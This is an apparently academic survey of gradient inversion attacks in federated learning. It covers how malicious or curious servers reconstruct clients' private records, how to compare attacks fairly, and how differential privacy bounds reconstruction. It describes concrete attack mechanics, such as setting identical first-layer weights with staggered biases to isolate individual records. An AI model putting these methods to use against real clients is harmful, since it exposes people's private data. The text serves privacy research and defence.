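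*No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents VGIA, an attack that uses no auxiliary data and assumes only that the server knows the smallest and largest value each input can take. The server sets the model's parameters but does not change its architecture. The attack mainly targets tabular data, such as census records. Errors in these reconstructions are often harder to spot than errors in photographs, because a wrong row of numbers may look as plausible as a real one.

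The attack requires a fully connected first layer with ReLU activations. Each neuron responds only to inputs on one side of a boundary, and the server gives all the neurons the same weights but different biases, so their boundaries are parallel. Suppose the client trains on (1, 3) and (5, 1), each with an error term of 2, and the server sets the weights of two neurons to (1, 0). With a bias of 0, the first neuron responds to both inputs, and its gradient is (12, 8) for the weights and 4 for the bias. With a bias of −3, the second responds only to (5, 1), and its gradient is (10, 2) for the weights and 2 for the bias. Subtracting the second gradient from the first leaves (2, 6) for the weights and 2 for the bias. Dividing (2, 6) by 2 gives (1, 3), the only input between the two boundaries. The server chooses the later layers so that it knows exactly how strongly each neuron affects the output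 and can correct for any differences before subtracting.

The server still has to find out whether a slice between two boundaries contains one record or several, so it changes the last layer's weights between rounds, which changes the error terms. Suppose a slice contains both records and first gives (12, 8). If the error terms change to 1 and 3, the same slice gives (1, 3) + (15, 3) = (16, 6), which is not a multiple of (12, 8). A slice that contained only (5, 1) would give (10, 2) and then (15, 3), which is 1.5 times (10, 2). In the full attack, the server cuts each occupied slice into smaller ones and checks whether the old result is a combination of the new ones. Diana and colleagues prove that if it is, then with probability 1 each smaller slice contains at most one record, provided the records in the slice are linearly independent.

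In a test on a client with 2,048 census records and a network with 1,000 neurons in its first layer, the server used VGIA to recover every record within 11 rounds and had verified them all by round 12. An earlier attack by largely the same team needed 20 rounds, even with an ideal setting that a real attacker wouldn't know. After four rounds, that attack had found nearly 1,000 correct records but also about 430 false ones, and the server could not tell them apart. VGIA produced no false records in this test. It also recovered a whole set of CIFAR-10 images in 12 rounds, though rounding errors prevented full recovery on a dataset of smartphone motion signals.

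These tests used FedSGD, with each client computing one gradient over its whole dataset. Under FedAvg, the model changes during local training and the boundaries drift. For a client with 1,024 records that made one pass in batches of 512, the server found an average of 804 correct records and 182 false ones after 30 rounds. With five passes in batches of 128, it found about 259 correct records and 27 false ones. Under these conditions, passing the check no longer guarantees that a record is correct, although most of the records that passed were.

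The attack depends on the client using the same data for a dozen rounds and accepting the parameters without inspecting them. Diana and colleagues suggest that the server can give the later layers realistic-looking weights. But every neuron in the first layer has the same weights, which ordinary training would almost never produce. A client could detect this by comparing two rows of the weight matrix.

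## What makes a comparison between attacks fair?

A reconstruction's score depends on both the attacker's algorithm and what the attacker knows. If a new attack outscores an old one but also has a pretrained generator that the old one lacks, readers can't tell whether the gain came from a better algorithm or from the generator. A matched comparison avoids this problem by giving every attack the same knowledge and powers.

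Let S(a, k) be the score of algorithm a when the attacker has knowledge k. Suppose a paper compares an old algorithm a₁ that uses little knowledge, k₁, with a new algorithm a₂ that uses more, k₂. The reported gain is the sum of two differences:

S(a₂, k₂) − S(a₁, k₁) = [S(a₂, k₂) − S(a₁, k₂)] + [S(a₁, k₂) − S(a₁, k₁)]

Only the algorithm changes in the first pair of brackets, and only the knowledge changes in the second. To separate the two effects, a researcher has to measure either S(a₁, k₂), the old algorithm with the new knowledge, or S(a₂, k₁), the new algorithm without the extra knowledge. The two choices can attribute different amounts to the algorithm and the knowledge, because one algorithm may make better use of the same knowledge than the other.

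What to hold fixed depends on what the researcher wants to know. A researcher comparing algorithms should give each one the same auxiliary knowledge, while one measuring how much a dataset helps an attacker should keep the algorithm fixed and vary the data.

### How a ranking reversed

Jeon and colleagues and *GI-PIP* both compared GIAS, an attack that searches with a generator, to the pixel-space attack by Geiping and colleagues. Both comparisons used 64×64-pixel ImageNet photographs, an untrained ResNet-18 as the client's model, and batches of four. But Jeon and colleagues used a generator trained on all of ImageNet, while *GI-PIP* allowed the attacker only the validation set, which is 3.8% of the data.

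| Attack | Source of the scores | Attacker's images | PSNR (dB) | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | Jeon and colleagues | None | 13.78 | 0.254 | 0.438 |
| GIAS | Jeon and colleagues | ImageNet | 15.58 | 0.390 | 0.302 |
| Pixels | *GI-PIP* | None | 13.69 | 0.27 | 0.607 |
| GIAS | *GI-PIP* | 3.8% of ImageNet | 13.36 | 0.28 | 0.587 |
| GI-PIP | *GI-PIP* | 3.8% of ImageNet | 16.12 | 0.41 | 0.517 |

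The average PSNR of GIAS was 1.80 dB higher than the pixel-space attack's in one paper, with the generator trained on ImageNet, and 0.33 dB lower in the other, with the one trained on 3.8% of the data. Raising PSNR by d decibels multiplies the mean squared error by 10^(−d/10), so the error of GIAS was about 34% lower in the first paper and about 8% higher in the second. These percentages describe a typical image rather than the average error, because averaging PSNR averages the logarithm of the error.

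The two papers also tested on different images. Jeon and colleagues averaged over ten samples from ImageNet's validation set, while *GI-PIP* averaged over 1,000 from the training set. The pixel-space attack provides a rough check on the effect of this difference, since it used no outside images in either paper. Its PSNR differed by only 0.09 dB, which suggests that the two sets of images were about equally hard to reconstruct. GIAS's PSNR was 2.2 dB lower in *GI-PIP*, so the generator is the most likely cause of that drop.

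The reversal is also narrow. Even with the weaker generator, GIAS stayed slightly ahead of the pixel-space attack on SSIM and LPIPS. On batches of eight, their PSNRs were almost equal, at 12.91 dB for GIAS and 12.96 dB for the pixel-space attack. On CIFAR-10 batches of four, GIAS still led, 16.5 dB to 15.3 dB, although its generator was trained on only 10,000 images. We can safely conclude that the ranking of the two attacks depends on the generator's training data, so anyone who claims that GIAS is better needs to say what those data were.

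*GI-PIP* also contains a better-matched comparison, in which GIAS and GI-PIP had the same auxiliary images. GI-PIP scored 2.8 dB higher, which corresponds to an error about 47% lower. This difference does reflect the algorithm, but it holds only for that amount of data, since GIAS scored higher once the attacker had more than about 70% of ImageNet.

Comparing scores across the two papers would hide this crossover. GI-PIP's 16.12 dB with 3.8% of ImageNet is higher than the 15.58 dB that Jeon and colleagues reported for GIAS with a generator trained on ImageNet. A reader who combined the two tables would conclude that GI-PIP is better at any amount of data, which *GI-PIP*'s own experiment contradicts. LPIPS is even less comparable, since the pixel-space attack scored 0.438 in one paper and 0.607 in the other with almost the same PSNR. The researchers may have computed LPIPS with different networks.

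### Two attackers in one study

Testing both attackers on the same observations removes the differences between papers. *A Privacy Study of Sparse Collaborative Inference* (Hoefler, Mueller and Samek, 2026) did this for collaborative inference, also called split computing. The client sends the server only the largest 5% of the features it computes, so the message contains both the values of these features and their positions. The study examines how much each part reveals about the client's image.

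The table gives two attackers' SSIM scores on small photographs of faces. One attacker has only the model and searches for an image that would produce the observed message, with a penalty that favours smooth images. The other has auxiliary images and uses them to train a decoder, a network that turns messages into images.

| What the server sees | Search without auxiliary images | Decoder with auxiliary images |
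|---|---|---|
| All features | 0.516 | 0.840 |
| Values and positions of the largest 5% | 0.436 | 0.754 |
| Only the positions of the largest 5% | 0.076 | 0.751 |
| Random positions | 0.143 | 0.276 |

Hoefler and colleagues write that the two attackers "differ only in the availability of auxiliary data". This is true of what the attackers know, but they also use different algorithms, since one searches and the other trains a network. The gap between 0.076 and 0.751 therefore reflects both the auxiliary data and the difference in method.

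The search scored lower with the true positions than with random ones. Since the true positions contain information about the image and random ones do not, the search must have used the information badly. Hoefler and colleagues attribute this to the search's hand-designed objective, which suits continuous values better than a list of positions. They suggest that searching the latent space of a trained generator might narrow the gap, but leave this to future work. The search too would then draw on outside images, so the comparison would come much closer to isolating the effect of the algorithm.

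Another of their experiments does isolate the value of the data. They trained the same decoder on different numbers of auxiliary images, from 100 to 100,000, with about 4,000 training steps each time. On TinyImageNet, a set of small ImageNet photographs, its SSIM from positions alone rose from 0.173 to 0.414. They point out that 100 images were enough to beat the search, which scored 0.059. However, returning the average image every time would have scored 0.145, so the decoder could have gained most of its lead over the search at 100 images without using the client's message. At 100,000 images, the decoder scored far above this baseline.

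### Mismatches that are easy to miss

Papers usually mention a pretrained generator because it is part of the attack's design. Other differences may appear only in an appendix or in the code.

Huang and colleagues tabulated the assumptions of four early attacks. Only the attack by Geiping and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew both the private labels and the batch-normalization statistics. Comparing its published scores with those of an attack that has to infer the labels would favor Geiping's attack. Giving the labels to every attack removes this mismatch, although an attack whose generator can produce images of a chosen class still benefits most from them.

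Hatamizadeh and colleagues point out that earlier attacks assumed fixed batch normalization statistics. A client that keeps these statistics fixed is easier to attack than one that trains normally, even if the network and images are the same.

Two attackers can also receive the same statistics and use them differently. In many networks, the running average after a training step is 90% of the old average plus 10% of the batch's value. Suppose the server sends a mean of 0.50 and the client's batch has a mean of 0.80. The client returns 0.9 × 0.50 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.53. Earlier attacks used the returned averages as the target, although these mostly reflect the values the server had sent. Valadi and colleagues reverse the calculation and get (0.53 − 0.9 × 0.50) / 0.1 = 0.80, the batch's exact mean. Their attack needs no more information than the earlier ones, so any improvement from this step comes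 from the algorithm.

**Overlap between the attacker's data and the client's.** If a generator was trained on the images under attack, a good reconstruction could come partly from memorized training data. *GI-PIP* avoids this by training its generators on one part of each dataset and attacking images from another. Separate images are not always enough, though, because two photographs may show the same person. In the main face test by Hoefler and colleagues, the decoder's training data could include other photographs of the people under attack. From positions alone, its reconstructions matched the right person out of 211 in 24.5% of cases, compared with about 0.5% by chance. When the researchers excluded those people from the training data, the rate fell only to 20.8%, so most of the leak did not depend on the overlap.

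The penalty weights, learning rate and number of iterations can all change an attack's ranking. A new attack has an advantage if its designers tune it on the test images but run the older attack with settings chosen for another dataset. Researchers can also use the private images after the attack to choose which reconstructions to score. Jeon and colleagues report both the average reconstruction and the best one in each batch, and argue that the best one better shows the worst-case threat. GIAS's lead was clearer on this measure. Comparing one attack's best image with another's average would exaggerate the difference.

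Selection is less obvious in *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints*, which examines an attacker who overestimates the batch size B and so reconstructs more than B images. The paper averages the scores of only the B best reconstructions and finds that a moderate overestimate generally improves or preserves quality. It argues that an attacker can usually recognize and discard poor images. That is plausible for images full of noise, but an attacker cannot tell which of two clean images is closer to the private one. Some of the improvement may therefore come from having more candidates. A fair comparison would give an older attack the same number of extra candidates.

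**Computation.** More iterations or random starts give a search more chances to succeed. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, by Valadi and colleagues, puts one attack at about 10,000 iterations, or about 100,000 if the attacker also searches for good settings. Learned attacks do much of their computation in advance. For example, GUIDE's diffusion denoiser was trained for 700,000 iterations before any attack, and comparing only the time per attacked image would leave out that training.

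Numerical precision can also matter. Valadi and colleagues found that, for one object-detection network, the attack's objective differed by only about 10⁻¹⁰ between an uninformed starting image and the client's image. Attacks in single precision failed for this reason alone, so the researchers had to switch to double precision. If one attack were run in single precision and another in double, a rounding problem would look like a difference between algorithms.

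The size of a trained network can also affect the ranking. Hoefler and colleagues tested what feature values reveal without their positions, using networks designed for unordered lists. These networks had 19 and 40 million parameters, compared with 2 million for the decoder that used positions. They still recovered no more than the average image, so they are unlikely to have failed because they were too small.

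### Objections to matching

Some attacks cannot use extra knowledge. An ordinary pixel-space attack, for example, does not use a generator, so giving the attacker 50,000 photographs does not change its results. It might seem unfair to withhold those photographs from GIAS, and also unfair to compare GIAS with an attack that does not use them.

However, an attacker who has the photographs can still choose to ignore them. The strongest attack at a given level of knowledge is therefore the best of all those that need that much knowledge or less:

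V(k) = the largest S(a, k) over all available algorithms a

Extra knowledge can never lower V(k), because the attacker can always use a method that doesn't need it. A server with 3.8% of ImageNet can use the pixel-space attack, GIAS or GI-PIP, and GI-PIP scored best of the three. On this view, the pixel-space attack belongs in the comparison at every level of knowledge, and its inability to use photographs counts as a weakness.

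Researchers can also adapt an older attack to use some of the extra knowledge. Hatamizadeh and colleagues started their search from the average of a public collection of X-rays, which requires no generator. Comparing a generator-based attack with a pixel-space attack that starts from such an average would show how much the generator improves on a very simple use of the same data.

A stronger objection is that matching can hide the most dangerous attack. The easiest way to match a group of attacks is to remove any knowledge they don't all have. In the study by Hoefler and colleagues, this would leave only the search, which scored an SSIM of 0.076 from positions alone. A reader might conclude that the positions are harmless, although the decoder scored 0.751 on the same observations.

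People who design defences also want one overall ranking, because they want to know whether any known attack gets through, whatever its designers assumed. *CENSOR* (2025), which proposes a defence, tests two attacks that work on pixels alongside GGL, GIAS and GIFD. It uses a batch size of one because this is the most favourable condition for the attacker. An unmatched test suits this purpose because, if a defence stops all five attacks, it does not matter much which of them had an unfair advantage.

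The ranking is less useful when an attack succeeds. If GIFD succeeds and the pixel-space attacks fail, the defender cannot tell whether a server without a suitable generator would still be a threat.

Reporting results separately for each level of knowledge answers all three objections. One table could cover attackers with no outside data, a second those with a small auxiliary dataset, and a third those with a generator trained on similar images. Attacks that need less knowledge can appear in the later tables too. The highest score in each table shows the strongest tested attack at that level, and the highest scores overall give the defender's ranking. The drawback is that this requires more testing, since five attacks at three levels can take fifteen sets of runs instead of five.

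Matching what the attacks know is less important when the attack with less knowledge wins, because extra knowledge cannot explain its lead. The lead comes from the algorithm or from better tuning. For example, FedLeak outperforms GGL and ROG, which both rely on outside knowledge. When the attack with more knowledge wins, that knowledge could explain the result, so matching still matters.

### How recent papers choose their baselines

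Many recent papers compare a new attack with the most similar earlier one. Ghosh and Bhattacharya (2026), in *A Path Integral Surrogate for Multi-Step Gradient Inversion in Federated Learning*, attack clients that take several local training steps. Earlier attacks of this type fit a surrogate model, a stand-in for the client's changing weights, and compute its gradient at one point along the path from the starting weights to the final ones. Ghosh and Bhattacharya combine gradients from several points and compare their attack with the strongest earlier one of the same type. This comparison tests one change well, but it does not show how surrogate-model attacks perform against attacks that use generators.

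*Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* also keeps most of an older attack unchanged, adding only a penalty derived from the gradients of fully connected layers to the objective of Geiping and colleagues. The paper considers only an honest-but-curious server without data from the client's distribution, and explains that GIAS, GIFD and GI-PIP all depend on outside information. Because the extra penalty comes from the gradient, an improvement over the older attack does not reflect additional data.

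Diana and colleagues compare VGIA, their malicious-server attack, with the earlier CTP attack under the same threat model, using the same client data and search direction. CTP keeps dividing the space between records until its slices are narrower than a threshold. A real attacker would have to guess this threshold, because the best value depends on how close together the client's records are.

To show how CTP performs with both perfect and imperfect knowledge, Diana and colleagues ran it with the ideal threshold, one that was too large and one that was too small. With a threshold that was too large, CTP never recovered all the census records, and about 8% of its reconstructions were false even after many rounds. With thresholds small enough to be safe, it needed at least twice as many rounds as VGIA to confirm its results.

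GUIDE's main comparison runs an existing attack with and without the new denoiser. For batches of four ImageNet photographs, denoising raised the PSNR of the Cocktail Party Attack from 12.7 to 15.1 dB. Carletti and colleagues say such improvements keep the same threat model, because it already allows the attacker to use surrogate images. But the Cocktail Party Attack, as they describe it, does not use them, whereas the denoiser was trained on about 85,000 image pairs built from them. The comparison therefore measures the combined effect of the denoiser and its training data. Giving the same images to a simpler method would help separate their effects.

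In a further test in *GUIDE*, Carletti and colleagues trained the denoiser on faces from one dataset, VGGFace2, and attacked clients with portraits from another, FFHQ. Denoising improved ROG's PSNR by 1.4 dB, compared with 1.7 dB when both sets of faces came from VGGFace2. It improved DreamSim, the score tuned to human judgements, by 0.17, compared with 0.26. The attack thus kept much of its advantage, but the mismatch was mild because both datasets show faces.

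Valadi and colleagues criticize attacks with learned priors because the scores do not show how much of the reconstruction came from the prior and how much from the gradient. They instead start the search from an image that contains a known, adjustable amount of information about the target. This keeps the algorithm fixed and gives an upper bound on what a prior could contribute. It does not measure what an actual generator contributes, and they say their conclusions do not extend to attacks with learned priors.

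Text attacks raise the same problems. Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues (2026) compare their attack, TIGER, with LAMP on an encoder, a type of language model in which each word's representation depends on the whole passage. They gave LAMP a newer and larger language model, Gemma 3, instead of the original GPT-2. They also tuned LAMP by starting it from the private text with added noise, and chose the settings that still worked with the most noise. Even so, LAMP recovered only about 10% of the words in a single 16-token passage, compared with 91% for TIGER. The result is convincing because this tuning gave LAMP an advantage that a real attacker would not have.

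Kalikman and colleagues had to leave out some attacks. In models that learn to predict the next word, the labels are the private text itself, so LAMP, which assumes the labels are known, would be given the text it is meant to recover. A version of LAMP without labels recovered nothing. Another attack, DAGER, could recover the words but not their order from the encoder they tested, which would leave about 10³⁵ arrangements to check for two passages of 16 tokens. Explaining why an attack was left out is more informative than reporting a failure that the test made inevitable.

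TIGER also has a small prior, because it draws its starting points from statistics of WikiText, the collection that supplied the private passages. Kalikman and colleagues took the statistics from film reviews instead and got almost identical results, which shows that the match between the two sources was not responsible for TIGER's success.

### A checklist for reading a comparison

- What did each attacker have besides the model and the update, such as labels, batch statistics, training settings, auxiliary images or a pretrained generator?
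- Do the attacker's data share any images, people or passages with the data under attack?
- Did the researchers change the algorithm, the knowledge or both?
- Did they tune every attack with equal care, and did they use the private data to choose settings or select reconstructions?
- Did every attack have similar computing time, numerical precision and numbers of random starts?
- How well does the prior score without the true gradient, and how well does an attack without outside data score on the same images?
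- Does the ranking stay the same when the attacker has more or less data?

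## Should a privacy test assume that the attacker has such knowledge?

Giving the simulated attacker a generator that suits the client's data may exaggerate the danger, because many servers have no such generator, but withholding it may let a weak defence pass. Clients who want protection from a better-informed attacker also usually have to add more noise to their updates, which makes the trained model less accurate.

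### The case for an informed attacker

Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, study an attacker who has every training record except one and tries to reconstruct the missing record. They call this attacker unrealistic but use it because a defence that withstands a very well-informed attacker also withstands weaker ones, but not vice versa. They also reject secrecy as a basis for privacy. A defence that works only while the server lacks a suitable dataset stops working when someone publishes one.

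Clients cannot take back an update once they have sent it. A server can store today's gradients and attack them in ten years with a generator that does not exist yet, and a medical scan may still be sensitive then.

Servers also usually have some knowledge of the training data before they attack. Balle and colleagues point out that an attacker who knows the model's purpose already knows what kind of record its developer found useful. In their experiments, the attacker's extra images did not have to come from the same distribution as the training data.

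Past tests also support assuming that the attacker has such knowledge, since defences that stopped pixel-space attacks looked much weaker against GGL and Learning to Invert. But both attacks also adapt to the defence, so outside images explain only part of their success. Much of what appears in GGL's images comes from its generator and the label.

*CENSOR* gives a clearer example, in which the attacker suspects that the client's image belongs to a known dataset. The attacker can compute the gradient of every image in the dataset and look for the one that matches the client's. This attack needs no generator and no search, so a defence that only makes the search harder does nothing to stop it.

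*Mitigating Gradient Inversion Risks in Language Models via Token Obfuscation* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, February 2026) applies the principle to text. Its defence replaces each token of the client's text, before training, with one that has a different meaning but a similar embedding, so an attacker who inverts the gradient perfectly recovers only the substitutes. Some earlier attacks assume that the attacker knows the labels or the exact length of each passage. Feng and colleagues accept that this may be unrealistic but do not rule it out, "to avoid providing an undue advantage to the defender". They also test attackers who know the defence and all its settings, and report that the strongest attacks recovered fewer than 2% of the original tokens.

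Labels and passage lengths are much easier to get than a generator matched to a hospital's scans, so the paper doesn't justify assuming that an attacker has unlimited knowledge. But its reasoning also applies to such generators. If the designers of a defence can decide what the attacker doesn't know, they can make almost any defence look good.

### The case against

Organizations often choose federated learning because no single party has enough data. If the server already had thousands of scans like those in the hospitals, it would have less need for the hospitals' data. A test that gives the server such a collection may therefore assume a situation in which there is little reason to use federated learning.

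This objection is strong for rare diseases and weaker elsewhere. Du and colleagues list Google's keyboard among the practical uses of federated learning, and public text is plentiful. A server may also have images that are good enough to build a prior but of little use for training a classifier. For example, a generator can learn from unlabelled images, while a diagnostic model usually needs a doctor's label on each one.

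Ziller, Riess and colleagues (2024) argue in *Bounding Reconstruction Attack Success of Adversaries Without Data Priors* that looking only at the worst case makes developers give up more accuracy than they need to. If hospitals add heavy noise to guard against an attacker who does not exist, their patients get a worse diagnostic model. This is a good reason not to base every decision on the informed attacker, but the test should still include that attacker. Hospitals need results for attackers with and without prior knowledge to judge how much accuracy to give up for privacy.

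Ziller and colleagues also object to the extreme case in which the attacker has a list of candidates that includes the client's image. They argue that such an attacker already has the image, so there is nothing left to reconstruct. But finding out which image on the list the client used can itself do harm. Balle and colleagues give the example of health data, where a person's presence in a dataset may reveal that they were tested or treated for a condition.

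### Two verdicts of limited threat

Du and colleagues conclude that gradient inversion attacks are "constrained, fragile, and easily defensible" in practice. They classify knowledge of the client's data distribution as a strong assumption, but they also base this conclusion on experiments with the training process and simple defences.

In one experiment, nine image classifiers were trained on CIFAR-10 for 100 rounds and attacked in every round. The attacks worked only early in training. Against VGG-11, for example, the PSNR of the reconstructed images stayed below 10 dB after about round 15. This gives little protection to a client who takes part from the start, because the server also receives the early updates. FedLeak also recovered images from models much later in training.

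Du and colleagues simulated 100 clients that processed their gradients before sending them. Rounding each entry to a 2-bit code stopped the attacks on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 and reduced accuracy by no more than 5%. They write that such simple steps defend against even the most powerful attacks, but none of the attacks they tested (a pixel-space attack, a latent-space attack and ROG) trains a network on defended gradients. Learning to Invert does, and with enough images similar to the private ones, it still worked when gradients were reduced to their signs, although on smaller networks. The claim that clients can defend themselves easily therefore depends partly on the disputed assumption that the server has no such images.

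Guo and colleagues similarly conclude that attacks that use generators pose a "minimal threat", because each kind depends on something the server may not have, such as a suitable generator, a client network with sigmoids or an auxiliary dataset. They advise clients to avoid sigmoids, use complicated networks and large batches, train for several local steps, and check the model they receive for tampering. They write that clients who do this need not worry about current attacks.

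Guo and colleagues' conclusion is broader than their tests. They place GIAS and GIFD in the same category as GGL, although both search beyond the latent code. GGL is the only attack they ran from this category, so their conclusion is well supported for GGL but untested for GIAS and GIFD, which are stronger attacks.

### Do public generators cover specialized data?

Needing a pretrained generator is also less of an obstacle if anyone can download one. Schwethelm, Kaiser and colleagues (2024), in *Visual Privacy Auditing with Diffusion Models*, used pretrained models from a public software library and judged that diffusion models were already available for enough kinds of data that attackers could be expected to benefit from them. In 2026, a server can download a generator of ordinary photographs or faces, but finding one that fits the client's data is harder.

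Schwethelm and colleagues measured this fit in a simplified setting where the attacker gets a noisy copy of the client's image and uses a diffusion model to remove the noise. They tried three mismatches:

- a model trained on CIFAR-10, used on CIFAR-100;
- a model trained on ImageNet, used on portraits;
- the same ImageNet model, used on chest X-rays.

A reconstruction counted as useless once it was no closer to the client's image than two random test images are to each other. The greater the mismatch, the less noise was needed to make reconstructions useless. But with little noise, the attack still produced reasonable reconstructions, even of X-rays.

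An unsuitable public generator therefore hinders the attacker, but mainly when images are already hard to recover from the update. The experiment does not show how well the same generator would work on a batch of mixed X-rays, because the attacker had a separate noisy copy of each image. A newer generator trained on a broader collection might do better than one trained on ImageNet.

Specialized data are not always scarce. The X-rays in this test came from CheXpert, a large public dataset, so a real attacker could train a generator on chest X-rays instead of using one trained on images of dogs and furniture. A server that coordinates research on a rare tumour may not have enough public data to do the same. Guo and colleagues' conclusion is therefore most convincing for clients with such rare data, and least convincing for those with faces and everyday photographs.

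### What differential privacy promises

The theory of privacy offers a way to protect clients without predicting which generator an attacker will have. Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect what an algorithm releases. Let M be a randomized algorithm, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every set S of possible outputs,

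P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. If ε = 1 and δ = 0, replacing one record can raise the chance of an output from 1% to at most 2.7%. DP-SGD, the standard method for training neural networks with differential privacy, shortens each example's gradient to a length of at most C and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation Cσ. To be protected from a curious server, clients have to do this before they send their updates.

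The inequality must hold for every pair of such datasets, so it protects a record even from an attacker who has all the others. In gradient inversion, such an attacker may know every other image in the batch and can subtract their gradients. Mixing images in a batch then gives no protection, so only the noise protects the remaining image.

### Reconstruction robustness

A value of ε doesn't directly tell a client whether an attacker can reconstruct their photograph. Balle and colleagues introduced reconstruction robustness to answer that question. Suppose the client's record Z comes from a distribution π, which the attacker knows. The attacker sees the output θ and produces a reconstruction R(θ), and ℓ measures the error. An algorithm is (η, γ)-reconstruction robust if, for every attack R and every choice of the other records,

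P[ℓ(Z, R(θ)) ≤ η] ≤ γ

In words, no attacker can get within an error of η more often than a fraction γ of the time.

The smallest possible γ depends on how well the attacker can guess without seeing the output. Balle and colleagues call this quantity κ:

κ = the largest P[ℓ(Z, z₀) ≤ η] over all fixed guesses z₀

This is the formal counterpart of a prior-only baseline. They prove that if an algorithm satisfies differential privacy with δ = 0, it is reconstruction robust with

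γ = κ · e^ε

If the client had used an unrelated record instead of Z, the output would contain no information about Z, so the attack would succeed with probability at most κ. Under differential privacy, switching back to Z can multiply the probability of any outcome, including a successful attack, by at most e^ε.

If the attacker has ten equally likely photographs of owls, κ is 0.1. With ε = 1, they can pick the right one at most 27% of the time.

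The attacker's knowledge enters the formula only through κ, but its effect can be large. Suppose a million images are equally likely and only an exact match counts. With ε = 10, e^ε is about 22,000, so the attacker succeeds at most 2.2% of the time. If better knowledge cuts the list to 10,000 images, the bound rises to 220% and no longer limits the attacker's success, even though the noise is the same.

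Balle and colleagues also calculate κ for an attacker who knows only that the record is a vector of d numbers with length at most 1. If a reconstruction counts as successful when its error is at most one half, κ is (1/2)^d. For a small colour image with 3,072 values, the bound remains useful up to an ε of about 2,100. If the attacker has a generator whose code has 64 numbers, as in GI-SMN, applying the same formula to the code lowers that limit to about 44. This is a rough illustration, because errors in a code are not errors in an image, but it shows how much of the apparent safety of a large ε comes from assuming that the attacker knows nothing about images.

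The bound assumes that the attacker knows the prior π exactly. Balle and colleagues justify this by noting that an attack based on a wrong prior can't beat the best attack based on the right one, so the bound also covers attackers with poor generators. Choosing π is the difficult step. They suggest that developers agree with experts on what counts as a successful reconstruction, and then estimate κ. They add that this estimate may not need to be very cautious, because real attackers rarely have all the other records, but they leave that question open.

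*Comparing privacy notions for protection against reconstruction attacks in machine learning* simplifies the estimate by treating a strong image prior as a shorter list of equally likely images. Real generators produce some images far more often than others. An attacker who guesses a common image therefore succeeds more often than if all the images on the list were equally likely, so this model can underestimate κ.

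*A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds* (2025) uses a finer baseline than κ, which is a single number for all reconstructions. Its baseline is the chance that a fresh record from the prior would be close to the particular reconstruction the attacker produced. A reconstruction of a typical healthy chest would resemble many patients' scans by chance, while one that correctly shows an unusual tumour would resemble very few and is therefore much stronger evidence of a leak.

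### A tighter bound for noisy gradients

DP-SGD uses Gaussian noise, for which δ is never exactly zero, so Balle and colleagues derive a separate bound for it. *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD* (Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle, 2023) tightens that bound and presents an attack that nearly reaches the new one. For ten equally likely candidates, one training step and σ = 1, the older bound limits the attacker's success rate to 52% and the newer one to 39%.

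Hayes and colleagues consider an attacker who has a short list of candidates, one of which is the client's record. They describe the list as what remains after the attacker has used all their other knowledge. They argue that if an attack is impossible for this attacker, it is also impossible for real attackers.

They also compared two attackers on MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 images. One saw only the final model but had auxiliary images, and the other saw the noisy gradient from every training step but had no auxiliary images. Both had all the other training records. When the noise was light, the attacker with the gradients had errors that were orders of magnitude smaller. The auxiliary images did not make up for seeing only the final model, so a test that specifies the attacker's images but not which updates they see leaves out a factor that is at least as important.

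### Bounding an attacker who has no images

Ziller and colleagues assume the opposite. Their attacker has no example images and no list of candidates, but can rewrite the client's model. The attacker replaces the network with a single linear layer, W·x, and uses its output as the loss. The gradient for W is then the image x itself, so without noise the attacker recovers it perfectly.

With DP-SGD, the attacker instead receives a darker, noisy copy, βx + ξ, where β is the factor that shortens the gradient and ξ is the noise. If the attacker uses this copy as the reconstruction, its expected error satisfies

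E[MSE] ≥ C²σ²

Noise alone contributes C²σ² to the mean squared error (MSE), and darkening the image can only add to it. If pixels range from 0 to 1, the expected PSNR is at most 10 · log₁₀(1 / C²σ²). For C = 1 and σ = 0.1, this gives an MSE of at least 0.01 and a PSNR of at most 20 dB.

Ziller and colleagues also computed the worst-case bound for the same settings, assuming an attacker with ten candidate images. For C = 1, σ = 1 and 1,000 pixels, that attacker can identify the image up to 38.9% of the time, compared with 10% by guessing. The attacker without images, given the same noisy gradient, gets a picture whose expected correlation with the original is at most 3.2%. The noise almost hides each pixel, but comparing the whole gradient with the ten candidates combines the evidence from all 1,000 pixels.

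The error formula describes one particular attack. It is not a lower bound on the error of every attacker without images, so developers should not treat it as a guarantee. At C = 1 and σ = 1, the formula gives an MSE of at least 1. An attacker who knows only the range of pixel values can ignore the gradient, return a plain grey image, and get an MSE of at most 0.25.

Ziller and colleagues do not recommend using it alone either, and advise developers always to report the worst-case bound as well. They expect the truth to lie between the two assumptions for many kinds of data, and note that an attacker could train a diffusion model on ImageNet and do substantially better than their figures. They also say their attacker may be too strong in another respect, because a client can easily refuse a model rewritten in this way.

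### Auditing with a diffusion model

Schwethelm and colleagues, a group that overlaps with Ziller's, tested the case in between. Their attacker rewrites the model in the same way and receives the same noisy image, but cleans it with a pretrained diffusion model. A diffusion model can start from any noise level, so the attacker finds the level that matches the noise in the gradient and runs the remaining denoising steps from there. The attacker uses a version of denoising that adds no new randomness, to keep the result close to the original.

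Schwethelm and colleagues attacked 5,000 test images from each of CIFAR-10, CelebA-HQ and ImageNet. Their results were better than those of an attacker without images and worse than those of an attacker who had the true image in a list of 256. The attacker with the list achieved almost perfect similarity, which they consider unrealistic for ImageNet.

The ratio of the clipping limit to the noise, μ, measures the amount of protection, with a lower μ meaning more privacy. At around μ = 20, the reconstructions began to differ from the originals but kept features such as the class, the colours or the person's gender. At μ = 5 and below, the diffusion model still produced realistic pictures, but they were no more similar to the originals than other test images were.

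A real attacker doesn't have the original, so they need another way to tell which details to trust. Schwethelm and colleagues suggest generating several reconstructions from the same gradient and keeping the features they share. In their tests, the similarity among five reconstructions was a good estimate of their similarity to the original. In one example, the gender stayed the same down to μ = 5, but the hair colour only down to μ = 20.

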